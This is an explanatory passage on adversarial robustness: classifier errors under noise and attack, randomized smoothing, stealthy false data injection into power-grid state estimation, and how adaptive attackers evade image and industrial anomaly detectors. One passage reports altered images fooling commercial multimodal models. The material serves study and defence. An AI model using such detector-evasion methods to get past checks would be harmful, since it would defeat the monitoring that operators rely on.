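Random noise as small as an attacker's perturbation is harmless, but natural disturbances can be far larger. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five strengths. The test measures average-case accuracy across these conditions, not worst-case accuracy.

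*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary Inception v3 network correctly labeled only 38.8% of the ImageNet-C images. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early deep network, with the later ResNet-50. The error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but corruption added about as many errors to both networks' totals.

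Some of the changes that caused errors look slight to a person. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a photograph gradually changes in scale, and the network ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. But resizing a photograph can greatly change the readings next to every edge, so a change that looks slight is not necessarily small in the sense of the panda example.

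Natural disturbances also have structure. Fog, for example, affects neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so its effects on the score may not cancel. Suppose that 55% of the weights in the panda example are positive and 45% are negative. Darkening the whole photograph by 0.066 then lowers the score by 10, because the effects of the extra positive weights add up. A change of 0.066 is ten times what the attacker needs, but only about a fortieth of what random signs need. Nobody chose the darkening to fool the classifier, but it happens to be partly aligned with the weights.

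Ford and colleagues accidentally found a case in which a small change fooled a classifier without any attack. A version of Inception v3 that they had trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on photographs with the heaviest random noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% on copies of those noisy photographs that had gone through ordinary JPEG compression, although a person can hardly see the difference. For one image, the predicted label changed from space shuttle to submarine. An investigator who saw only the wrong label could easily suspect an attack.

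### Errors under heavy noise and errors close by

Ford and colleagues also found a link between the errors that heavy noise causes and adversarial examples. If the boundary is flat, the distance from an image to the nearest error is

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each reading, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the bell curve.

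For example, the photographs in CIFAR-10 are 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so d is 3,072. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original. By the formula, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, so a chosen change about 24 times smaller than the typical noise can make the classifier fail.

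Ford and colleagues measured noise errors and searched for nearby errors in several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused the network to label a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But they also found an image at a distance of only 0.024 that the network labelled as an indri, a kind of lemur. The formula is therefore a good guide to the distance of a typical error, but it doesn't guarantee that there are no closer ones.

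Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an image, and a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is less than one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies are then within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a similar limit for a simple artificial data set in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, and that limit also applies to every possible classifier.

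This makes adversarial examples hard to eliminate. With σ = 0.1, the classifier can misclassify at most one noisy copy in 3.5 million if half of the copies are to be at least 0.5 from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images.

The link also limits what an investigator can learn from the wrong label. Ford and colleagues plotted slices through the set of images that a network gets wrong, and found that random noise and an attack produced errors in the same connected region. In those slices, the attack's error differed only in being closer to the clean image. An operator who receives an altered image usually has no clean copy from which to measure that distance.

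### Training on random noise and training on attacks

Adding random noise to the training images hardly helps, even when the noise is as large as the attacker's perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.25, which is much more than in the panda example but still leaves the digits readable.

| Training images | Error rate on attacked digits |
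|---|---|
| Clean | 89.4% |
| With 0.25 added to or subtracted from each reading at random | 86.2% |
| With a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 added to each reading | 90.4% |
| Clean images and attacked ones | 17.9% |

In the panda example, random changes of 0.0066 move the score by about 0.026 out of 10. A noisy training image is therefore about as easy to classify as a clean one, and sometimes slightly easier, so training on it does very little to help the network resist the attack.

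The network in the last row of the table underwent adversarial training. The software takes a training image, looks for a small change that greatly increases the network's error on it, then adjusts the network to label the changed image correctly. It has to search for new attacks as the network changes. In effect, the objective is to minimise worst-case loss instead of average-case loss. With a linear classifier, an attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training favours classifiers that reach a high score while keeping that sum small.

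Training on random noise helps more if the noise is much heavier than the attack. Ford and colleagues found that training on heavy noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. This fits their formula, since a network that makes fewer errors under heavy noise should have its nearest errors farther from the original input.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks. In most cases, adversarial training improved accuracy under random noise more than methods designed for that purpose did, but training for random noise did not protect against attacks as well as adversarial training did.

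Adversarial training protects a classifier against the worst small changes to an image, but it can make the classifier worse at handling some natural changes. Ford and colleagues tested networks on photographs with severely altered contrast and measured an accuracy of 55.3% for an adversarially trained network and 85.7% for an ordinary one.

It can also be hard to tell whether a defence works. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that researchers had since broken, and none of them improved accuracy under random noise either. They suggest using noise as a quick check, because a defence that moves errors farther from the original image should also improve accuracy under noise. But passing the check is weak evidence that a defence works. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had also broken, still made a network's labels about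 40% more stable under small natural changes.

### Using random noise to guarantee a label

Random noise can give firm protection if the operator adds it while the classifier is in use. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a method that works in three steps:

1. The operator makes many copies of the image and adds fresh bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every reading of each copy.
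2. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies.
3. The operator takes the most common label as the answer.

If the attacker has moved the original image by a small amount, all the noisy copies move by the same amount. The noise is much larger than this movement, so the copies still come from nearly the same range of images, and the vote can change only slightly. With two possible labels, if the winning one gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

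R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of the votes go to "panda", R is 1.16. A change of length 0.5 could reduce the share to 91% at worst. With more than two labels, R also depends on the share of the runner-up.

This is Ford and colleagues' formula again, with p as the share of correct labels in place of the share of errors. For an ordinary classifier, it only estimates how far away the nearest error is. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst possible case for a majority vote, which turns the estimate into a guarantee. (The operator can estimate the vote shares only from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the operator can set in advance.)

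The guarantee covers only small changes, and the noise costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

| Length of change covered | Correct with no attack | Correct and guaranteed | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 could move a single reading from 0 to 1, or all 150,528 readings by 0.0026 each, which is less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The noise that provides this protection has a typical length of 194. The attack on the panda has a length of 2.6, which is beyond the third row. These results are from 2019, when smoothing was the only method with a guarantee that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

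### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most tests of defences use attacks and do not provide a guarantee. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change every reading by up to a fixed limit. A public ranking called RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the adversarially trained networks in that ranking, which date from 2018 to 2024. The table gives averages:

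| Images and limit per reading | Networks | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same design. For many of the CIFAR networks, Bunzel had to use a similar design instead, so those figures are less exact.

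The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate under attack. That is far better than no defence, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images, even though they are tiny photographs with only ten possible labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) separately reports results for eleven robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same limit of 4/255. The networks were 70% to 79% accurate on clean images and 39% to 54% under AutoAttack.

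An attack that changes every reading of a 224 by 224 photograph by the full limit of 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, twice the largest length in Cohen and colleagues' table. The robust accuracies are therefore unproven, and a stronger attack than AutoAttack could lower them.

Large commercial models that describe images are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows cases in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, described a slightly altered image of a panda as a dog. The researchers selected these examples, so the cases do not indicate how often such attacks succeed. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that altered images also misled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the researchers had no access to either model's internals. Keeping a classifier's weights secret therefore does not limit an attacker to random noise,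 because changes that fool one model often fool others.

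## Manipulation that produces no anomaly

Someone who falsifies sensor readings may deceive the operator without the detector making a mistake. If the false readings are exactly what a healthy system could have sent, the detector is correct to find nothing unusual in them. This differs from altering a photograph to fool a classifier, which works because the classifier makes a mistake.

The argument that this can happen has three premises:

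1. An anomaly detector flags readings that fit normal behaviour badly.
2. An attacker can choose some of the readings.
3. Some false readings fit normal behaviour perfectly.

The conclusion is that the detector never flags some manipulation.

The argument needs a further assumption, that the attacker can change enough readings to produce a false set that fits. An attacker might control only one meter when every such set requires changing two. The main objections concern this assumption.

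The word "never" is also slightly too strong, because false readings that fit as well as genuine ones still set off alarms at the usual false-alarm rate. Those alarms don't help the operator detect the manipulation.

### Three meters

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. The voltage angle at a point in the grid is how far the voltage cycle there runs ahead of the cycle at a reference point. Power flows along a line from the end with the larger angle to the end with the smaller one, roughly in proportion to the difference.

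Suppose meters 1 and 2 read the angles x₁ and x₂ at the two ends of a line. Meter 3 reads the power flow, scaled to equal x₁ − x₂. Each meter has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true angles are 5 and 3 degrees, so without noise the readings would be (5, 3, 2).

Three readings of two unknowns leave room for one check, which is that z₁ − z₂ − z₃ should be close to zero. The usual test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of the noise. Engineers call the result a chi-squared score, and for these three meters it comes to

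score = (z₁ − z₂ − z₃)² / (3 × 0.1²)

A threshold of 3.84 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table leaves out the noise to keep the numbers simple:

| Readings | What the attacker changed | Estimated angles | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | Nothing | 5 and 3 | 0 | No |
| (6, 3, 2) | Meter 1 | 5.67 and 3.33 | 33.3 | Yes |
| (6, 3, 3) | Meters 1 and 3 | 6 and 3 | 0 | No |

As with the two gauges on the water tank, the alarm for (6, 3, 2) does not show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals have the same size. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) describes attacks that set off the alarm but lead the operator's software to discard genuine readings as bad.

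A healthy grid with angles of 6 and 3 would produce the same readings, (6, 3, 3). The operator therefore believes that the line carries 50% more power than it does, and no analysis of these three numbers can reveal the error. Kearns and Li's proof about malicious examples also relies on two situations that look identical to the learner.

An attacker who controlled only meter 1 could not have done this. Changing any single reading by d creates a mismatch of d in the check and gives a score of d²/0.03, which reaches the threshold when d is 0.34. A change of that size moves the estimate of x₁ by only 0.23, and it would still set off the alarm about half the time, because noise increases the mismatch about as often as it reduces it.

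If the attacker controls only one meter, all three premises are true, but the conclusion is false whenever the change to the reading is large enough to be useful. An attacker who controls any two of the three meters can choose a false state that leaves no residual.

### False data injection

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. They used a linear measurement model,

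z = Hx + e

where H is a table of numbers with one row for each meter and one column for each unknown. For the three meters, the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the readings, and that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The operator then receives

z + a = Hx + e + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are the readings that a grid in state x + c would have sent, with the same noise. The best-fitting estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

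(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before the attack. For the readings (6, 3, 3), c is (1, 0) and Hc is (1, 0, 1). The numbers in c can be as large as the attacker likes, because they cancel out of the residual completely. Liu and colleagues named this false data injection.

Power engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that agree with one another, but these methods all start by testing whether the residual is too large. If it isn't, they don't look for bad readings.

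In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that engineers already knew residual tests miss some errors, such as certain mistakes about how the grid is connected. Their work was new in asking how someone could deliberately exploit this weakness.

The false estimate matters because other decisions depend on it. In *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, Mohammad (2018) simulated a small electricity market in which false readings made one line appear congested. The price at one location rose from $15 to about $33 per megawatt-hour, although the line actually had spare capacity.

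### Distance from what is physically possible

The linear model is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warned that it becomes inaccurate for large grids. The full alternating-current equations multiply voltages by sines and cosines of angles, so adding Hc no longer works exactly.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, explain why the problem persists in the full model. The noise-free readings for all possible states of the grid form a surface. For the three meters, this surface is the plane z₁ = z₂ + z₃, and for a real grid it is curved.

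The chi-squared score is the squared distance from the readings received to the nearest point of this set, measured in units of the noise. A fault or a careless attack usually moves the readings farther from the set, which raises the score. An attacker who moves them along the set leaves the score about the same.

The set therefore limits what the software can detect. Even if an engineer improves how the software calculates distance from the set, a false reading on the set is still at distance zero.

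Xiao and Weng tested this on simulated grids with 14, 30, 39, 57, 118 and 200 buses, the points where lines, generators or customers connect. Most of these grids are standard IEEE models. Each simulation used demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and produced 1,440 sets of readings with 2% noise.

A neural network learned the set of possible readings from past data. Xiao and Weng gave it the general form of the power equations but not the characteristics of the individual lines. They then used it to produce false readings for a different state, and counted how many passed a chi-squared test set to a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the share that failed:

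| Size of the change, relative to the main experiment | False readings that set off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 7.6% |

In the main experiment, false readings set off the alarm about as often as genuine readings should. A detector that learned normal behaviour from data did no better, flagging 1.6% to 5.4% of the false readings across the same range.

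The rise to 7.6% is small, but an operator could notice it over a long attack by counting alarms. If successive sets of readings were independent, 1,000 unmanipulated sets would trigger about 50 alarms, give or take seven, and 1,000 sets with the largest changes in the table would trigger about 76. A single alarm would still be weak evidence of an attack.

Xiao and Weng also proved that if the network had learned the set perfectly, the alarm rate would not rise at all, however large the change. Its learning was imperfect, and the errors push larger changes further off the set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker can come close to the theoretical limit in a simulation, but weaker evidence about a working grid, where equipment and connections change during the period covered by the data an attacker would have to learn from.

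### Systems that change over time

These tests check each set of readings on its own. An operator who also forecasts from earlier readings can rule out many false readings that are physically possible in isolation.

For example, suppose a tank loses 10% of its depth every hour through an outlet, and a pump adds 30 cm an hour. The depth settles at 3.00 m. If an attacker makes the only gauge read 3.20 m, that single reading is possible. But a tank that was 3.20 m deep would be 3.18 m deep an hour later, and then 3.16 m. To match this pattern, the attacker has to let the false 20 cm shrink by 10% an hour, which leaves only 1.6 cm after a day. The sudden jump at the start also reveals the attack if the operator was already watching.

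Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare static monitors, which check each set of readings separately, with dynamic monitors, which use the system's equations of motion and the whole record of readings. Their general condition is that an attack escapes a dynamic monitor only if the system could have produced the same record in normal operation, from some starting state.

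In the 14-bus grid, an attacker who alters four readings can escape a static monitor. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that no attacker can escape a dynamic monitor by altering readings, however many, as long as one angle reading is trustworthy. The history of that reading is enough to work out the state of the whole grid, so any false reading elsewhere contradicts it.

The result assumes that the attacker only falsifies readings. An attacker who can also interfere with the physical system could, for example, draw water from the tank while keeping the gauge reading at 3.00 m, and the record would look like an ordinary day's.

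Pasqualetti and colleagues give a larger example, a model of a town's water supply with 96 junctions, 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. The attacker takes water from a reservoir, falsifies the readings of the one sensor that would show the loss, and adjusts a pump to keep the pressure normal elsewhere. The other six sensors give accurate readings, which show no change.

An attacker may not need to falsify any readings. In a model of a grid with three generators, the operator measures only the angle and speed of generator 1. Disturbances at two other points in the grid cancel each other's effect on generator 1 while driving generators 2 and 3 out of control. The effects cancel whatever the characteristics of the lines, because both disturbances must pass through the same point to reach the sensors.

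The result changes if the operator replaces one sensor, so that the two sensors measure the angle of generator 1 and the voltage angle at a bus on another part of the grid. The two disturbances can then reach the sensors by separate routes, and for almost any characteristics of the lines, the attacker cannot hide them from an operator who knows the state of the grid when the attack begins. If the operator does not know that state, some attacks remain undetectable, but the values that Pasqualetti and colleagues calculated imply that these attacks fade with time, as the false 20 cm in the tank did.

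An operator can expose an attacker who plays back old recordings by sending test signals into the system that the attacker cannot predict. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that these signals make no difference against the worst attack, in which the attack's effects cancel out in the sensors. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to everything else, so the attack's effects cancel out with or without the signal.

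All of this assumes that the operator's equations are exact. In practice they are approximate and the readings are noisy, so a dynamic monitor has to tolerate some mismatch between the two. An attacker can keep the manipulation within that tolerance, for instance by shifting the readings slowly away from their true values. Attacks that are undetectable without noise therefore remain undetectable with it, and noise can make other attacks undetectable too.

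### How many meters the attacker needs

One objection to the argument is that a real attacker can access only a few of the meters. Many meters are in fenced, locked substations, and Liu and colleagues agree that tampering with them is difficult.

The protection this provides depends on which meters the attacker can reach. With m meters and n unknowns, control of any m − n + 1 meters is always enough for false data injection. That is two of the three meters in the small example, but 823 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus grid, the largest that Liu and colleagues tested.

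Fewer meters are often enough. Liu and colleagues picked meters at random and checked whether any stealthy change was possible:

| Meters the attacker controls | 118-bus grid | 300-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, chosen at random | About 10% of trials | About 60% of trials |
| More than 40%, chosen at random | Less than certain | Nearly every trial |
| More than 60%, chosen at random | Nearly every trial | Nearly every trial |
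| Four meters, chosen with knowledge of the grid | Possible | Possible |

Four meters were also enough in the three smaller test grids, the smallest of which has nine buses. A large grid is no safer than a small one in this respect because most of its buses have only a few neighbours. The angle at a bus on the end of a single line affects only a handful of nearby readings, so meters elsewhere provide no check on it, however many there are. An attacker who wants to set one particular angle to a chosen value generally needs more meters, about ten in most cases in the 300-bus grid.

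Operators install more meters than they strictly need, so honest readings can expose false ones. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) proves that a false data injection leaves a trace whenever the readings the attacker did not touch are enough to determine the state.

A stealthy change Hc is zero for every untouched meter, so those meters would read the same in the true state and the false one. If the untouched meters are enough to determine the whole state, a false reading elsewhere must leave a residual. In the three-meter grid, any two meters determine both angles, so a false reading on one meter leaves a residual but a coordinated change to two does not.

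Redundancy therefore makes a stealthy attack harder where several meters cover the same unknown, but it does not rule one out. Sanjab and colleagues studied the 14-bus grid with only 17 meters, and a stealthy attack needed as few as two of them. In Liu and colleagues' version of the same grid, with meters at every bus and on every line, the smallest attack they found needed four.

With 17 meters, securing three well-chosen ones would stop every stealthy attack on fewer than three meters. To stop all stealthy attacks, the operator would have to secure 13, which is also the number of unknown angles, so the secured meters would have to determine the state on their own. Pasqualetti and colleagues' example needs only one trusted reading, but it depends on an exact model of how the grid's state changes over time.

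### What the attacker needs to know

Calculating a = Hc also requires H, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the properties of its lines. Liu and colleagues point out that maintenance and unexpected breakdowns often change the connections, and that normally only the control centre has the current layout.

An attacker who only partly knows the system can falsify readings by only a limited amount before triggering the alarm. Suppose maintenance has changed the line in the three-meter example, and meter 3 now reads 0.8(x₁ − x₂). The operator has updated the software, but the attacker does not know about the change. The true readings are (5, 3, 1.6), and the attacker adds 1 to meters 1 and 3 as before. To be consistent with the other two reported readings, meter 3 should read 2.4, but it reads 2.6. The score is 1.8, below the threshold of 3.84. If the attacker adds 2 instead, the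 mismatch doubles, the score rises to 7.0 and the alarm goes off.

An attacker can also replace some of this knowledge with data. Xiao and Weng's network never received the characteristics of the lines, but it needed a long record of past readings. When Xiao and Weng cut the record from 1,440 sets of readings to 144, more of the false readings failed the test. More also failed when the network had to learn without the general form of the power equations. In the 14-bus grid, the alarm rate rose gradually as the attacker controlled fewer meters, then sharply once too few were left.

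Secrecy about the grid makes false data injection harder, but it is a poor reason to trust a detector that raises no alarm. Companies that analyse a utility's data may hold the records an attacker would need, and Xiao and Weng name them as a possible source of leaks.

Liu and colleagues suggest that experienced operators might also notice something odd that the software accepts. In 2009 they warned that errors could grow in later calculations and lead to catastrophic results, because those calculations assume that the residual test catches nearly all large errors. In the 2011 version, they concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The mathematics had not changed, but they gave more weight to what an attacker would have to know and have access to, which seems the better guide to the practical risk in the grids they had in mind.

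### What the detector still prevents

Residual tests are still useful. When Mohammad added random false data to the readings in a simulation of a five-bus grid, the tests detected it and identified the reading to discard. Only changes of the form Hc went undetected. An attacker who does not know about the test, or who can alter only a single well-covered meter, is likely to be detected too.

The tests also restrict an attacker who knows about them. Without a test, someone who controlled all the meters in the 300-bus grid could send any 1,122 numbers. To leave no residual, the attacker has to choose a false state, which consists of about 300 numbers that determine the other readings. The operator may therefore see a false state, but it has to be one that the grid could be in.

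Lowering the threshold further restricts attackers who cannot produce a perfect fit. In the three-meter example, a threshold of 1.64 instead of 3.84 would cut the largest undetected change to a single meter from 0.34 to 0.22. But one in five sets of untampered readings would then set off a false alarm, and the readings (6, 3, 3) would still score zero.

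## Detectors facing an attacker who adapts to them

False data injection gives a detector nothing to find, but many other manipulations leave traces. An operator could collect examples of manipulated data and train a detector to recognise them. Such detectors often catch nearly all the manipulated data in a test collection, but they do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and looks for a manipulation that it misses.

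### Static and adaptive evaluation

In a static evaluation, researchers fix the attacks beforehand and count how many the detector flags. In an adaptive evaluation, they choose the attacks against the particular detector they are testing. If s(z) is the detector's score for the readings z and τ is its alarm threshold, the two evaluations measure different things:

static detection rate = share of a fixed list of attacks for which s(z) > τ

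adaptive detection rate = share of cases in which s(z) > τ for every attack that fits the budget and achieves the attacker's aim

Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 possible manipulations. Its detection rate is 99% in a static test that uses each manipulation equally often, but zero against an adaptive attacker who can find the one it misses and use it every time.

The adaptive rate is also harder to measure. Researchers have to search for the attacks and may miss the best one, so the rate they measure is only an upper limit on the true rate.

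Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give an example of what a detector can learn from fixed attacks. One detector of altered images breaks each image down into standard patterns and measures how much the least important ones contribute. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, these patterns contribute far more to adversarial examples than to genuine images, because they lie mostly in the black frame around each digit, which typical attacks brighten slightly.

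An attacker can avoid this detector by leaving those patterns unchanged, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this works. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have no black frame, they found no detectable difference between genuine and altered images even without this evasion.

### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They began with an attacker who does not know the detector exists, which amounts to a static evaluation. They then considered an attacker who knows everything about the detector and searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping the detector's score low. This informed attacker could evade all ten detectors.

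The table shows how much the detector increased the size of the changes the informed attacker had to make. Length means the same here as it did for the altered panda.

| What the detector examines | Images | Attacks caught when the attacker is unaware of it | Average length of change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself, with a second network trained on altered images | Digits | 98% | 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector |
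| Inner layers of the classifier | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.227, compared with 0.169 |
| Whether the label is stable when parts of the network switch off at random | Digits | 75% | 3.68, compared with 2.05 |
| The same | Photographs | 95% | 1.1, about five times as much as without the detector |

The detector in the first row caught 98% of the attacks from an attacker who didn't know about it and none from an attacker who did, whose changes were only slightly larger. Changes of about 3.7 on digits are close to what a person would notice, but all the changes on photographs remained invisible.

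Even a static score depends heavily on which attacks the researchers choose. The detector in the second row caught 99% of attacks made with two older, simpler methods, but only 81% of those made with a stronger method, which also led to many false alarms. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even though the attacker made no effort to avoid them.

The detector in the last two rows was the hardest to evade. It runs the classifier 30 times, each time with different parts switched off, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, which made it look much safer than it was. They found that the search was working badly because of how they had written its goal. After they rewrote it, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

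Keeping the detector secret helped little. In another test, the attacker knew how the detector had been trained but had neither the detector itself nor its training images, so the attacker trained a copy and attacked that. For one detector tested on handwritten digits, 98% of these attacks also worked on the original. They changed the images by 5.3 on average, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector.

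### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that an eleventh must fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. He considers a classifier that may also reject an image as suspicious, and calls it robust for a photograph up to distance ε if it does two things:

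- It labels the unaltered photograph correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε.

The option to reject seems to make the task much easier. But Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can use it to build an ordinary classifier that is robust up to distance ε/2 and never rejects anything. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the image it receives. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier gives the detector's label.
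2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph by at most ε/2. The original photograph is then within the search area, and the detector accepts it, so the search finds at least one accepted image. Every image in the search area is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is robust up to ε, so any image it accepts there has the correct label.

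Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, and a water tank with three gauges works the same way. Ignoring noise, the operator can tell that something is wrong when one or two gauges are false, because the readings disagree. The operator can work out the true depth by majority only if at most one gauge is false, so three gauges allow twice as many errors to be detected as corrected.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can become a detector that is robust up to ε, by rejecting every image that lies within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. But this detector can raise many false alarms. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's analysis is 75.3% accurate when an attacker can change every reading by up to 8/255. Converted into a detector, it would handle changes of up to 16/255 equally well, but it would reject or mislabel about a quarter of unaltered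 photographs.

Both constructions can take far too long to run. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 readings, and if each may move up to four steps either way, the search area contains 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. More efficient searches exist, but none is guaranteed to succeed on a neural network in a practical amount of time. So the proof doesn't rule out that someone could build a good, fast detector without being able to build a good, fast classifier.

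Tramèr considers this unlikely with current techniques. His construction requires no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. For instance, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already produce a network that correctly labels every attacked training image but still fails on many new ones. This argument from experience is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

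The reduction is most useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy against changes of length 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% at that length. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

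Another detector supposedly had at least 74% robust accuracy on handwritten digits against changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes this large can often replace a digit with a genuine picture of another one, and no detector can flag the replacement without also flagging genuine pictures.

Proven results closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector with a guaranteed 37% for changes twice as large, up to 8/255.

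### Detectors in industrial plants

Tramèr's theorem concerns software that has to give the correct label. A detector in a factory or waterworks instead judges whether a run of readings from many sensors looks normal. An attacker there may change some readings greatly but has to keep the whole run plausible.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors that learn normal behaviour from plant records instead of using the plant's equations. The attacker tried to conceal a disturbance by replacing some of the readings that reached the detector, and three of the four detectors were susceptible. In some tests, false readings that never changed reduced the detection rate to zero, although a human operator could have noticed them.

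Unlike false data injection, these attacks broke the physical rules of the plant. The detectors missed the attacks because they had not reliably learned those rules.

The remaining detector resisted all the attacks that Erba and Tippenhauer tried. They attribute its resilience to the properties of sensor data that a detector can check:

- Spatial consistency means that readings from related sensors agree. For example, someone who replays old footage from one security camera may show sunshine while it is raining outside.
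- Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the ones before it, including at the moment when the false readings begin.
- Statistical properties include the average of a sensor's readings and the amount of noise in them.

One published detector handles each sensor separately, so it cannot detect when two sensors contradict each other. Detectors can also miss violations of properties they are designed to check, and some attacks succeeded even though those checks should have ruled them out.

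*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies two scaled-down water plants built for research. In each, a neural network predicts the plant's next state and raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from the prediction. The plants also have rule checkers. One rule requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the level in the first tank reads 500 mm or less.

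Standard attacks on the neural network had little success when the rule checkers were also running, so Jia and colleagues developed an attack that works against both. It reduced the network's accuracy by over 50% on average without triggering alarms from the rule checkers. Training the network on examples of the attack generally helped only when the false changes were large.

The attacker in this study is an insider who can alter data between the controllers and the equipment, knows the network completely and can test whether data will pass the rules. An outsider who controls one gauge would have a much harder task. The result is strong evidence that the detector cannot be the only protection against such an insider, but weak evidence of how it would perform against less capable attackers.

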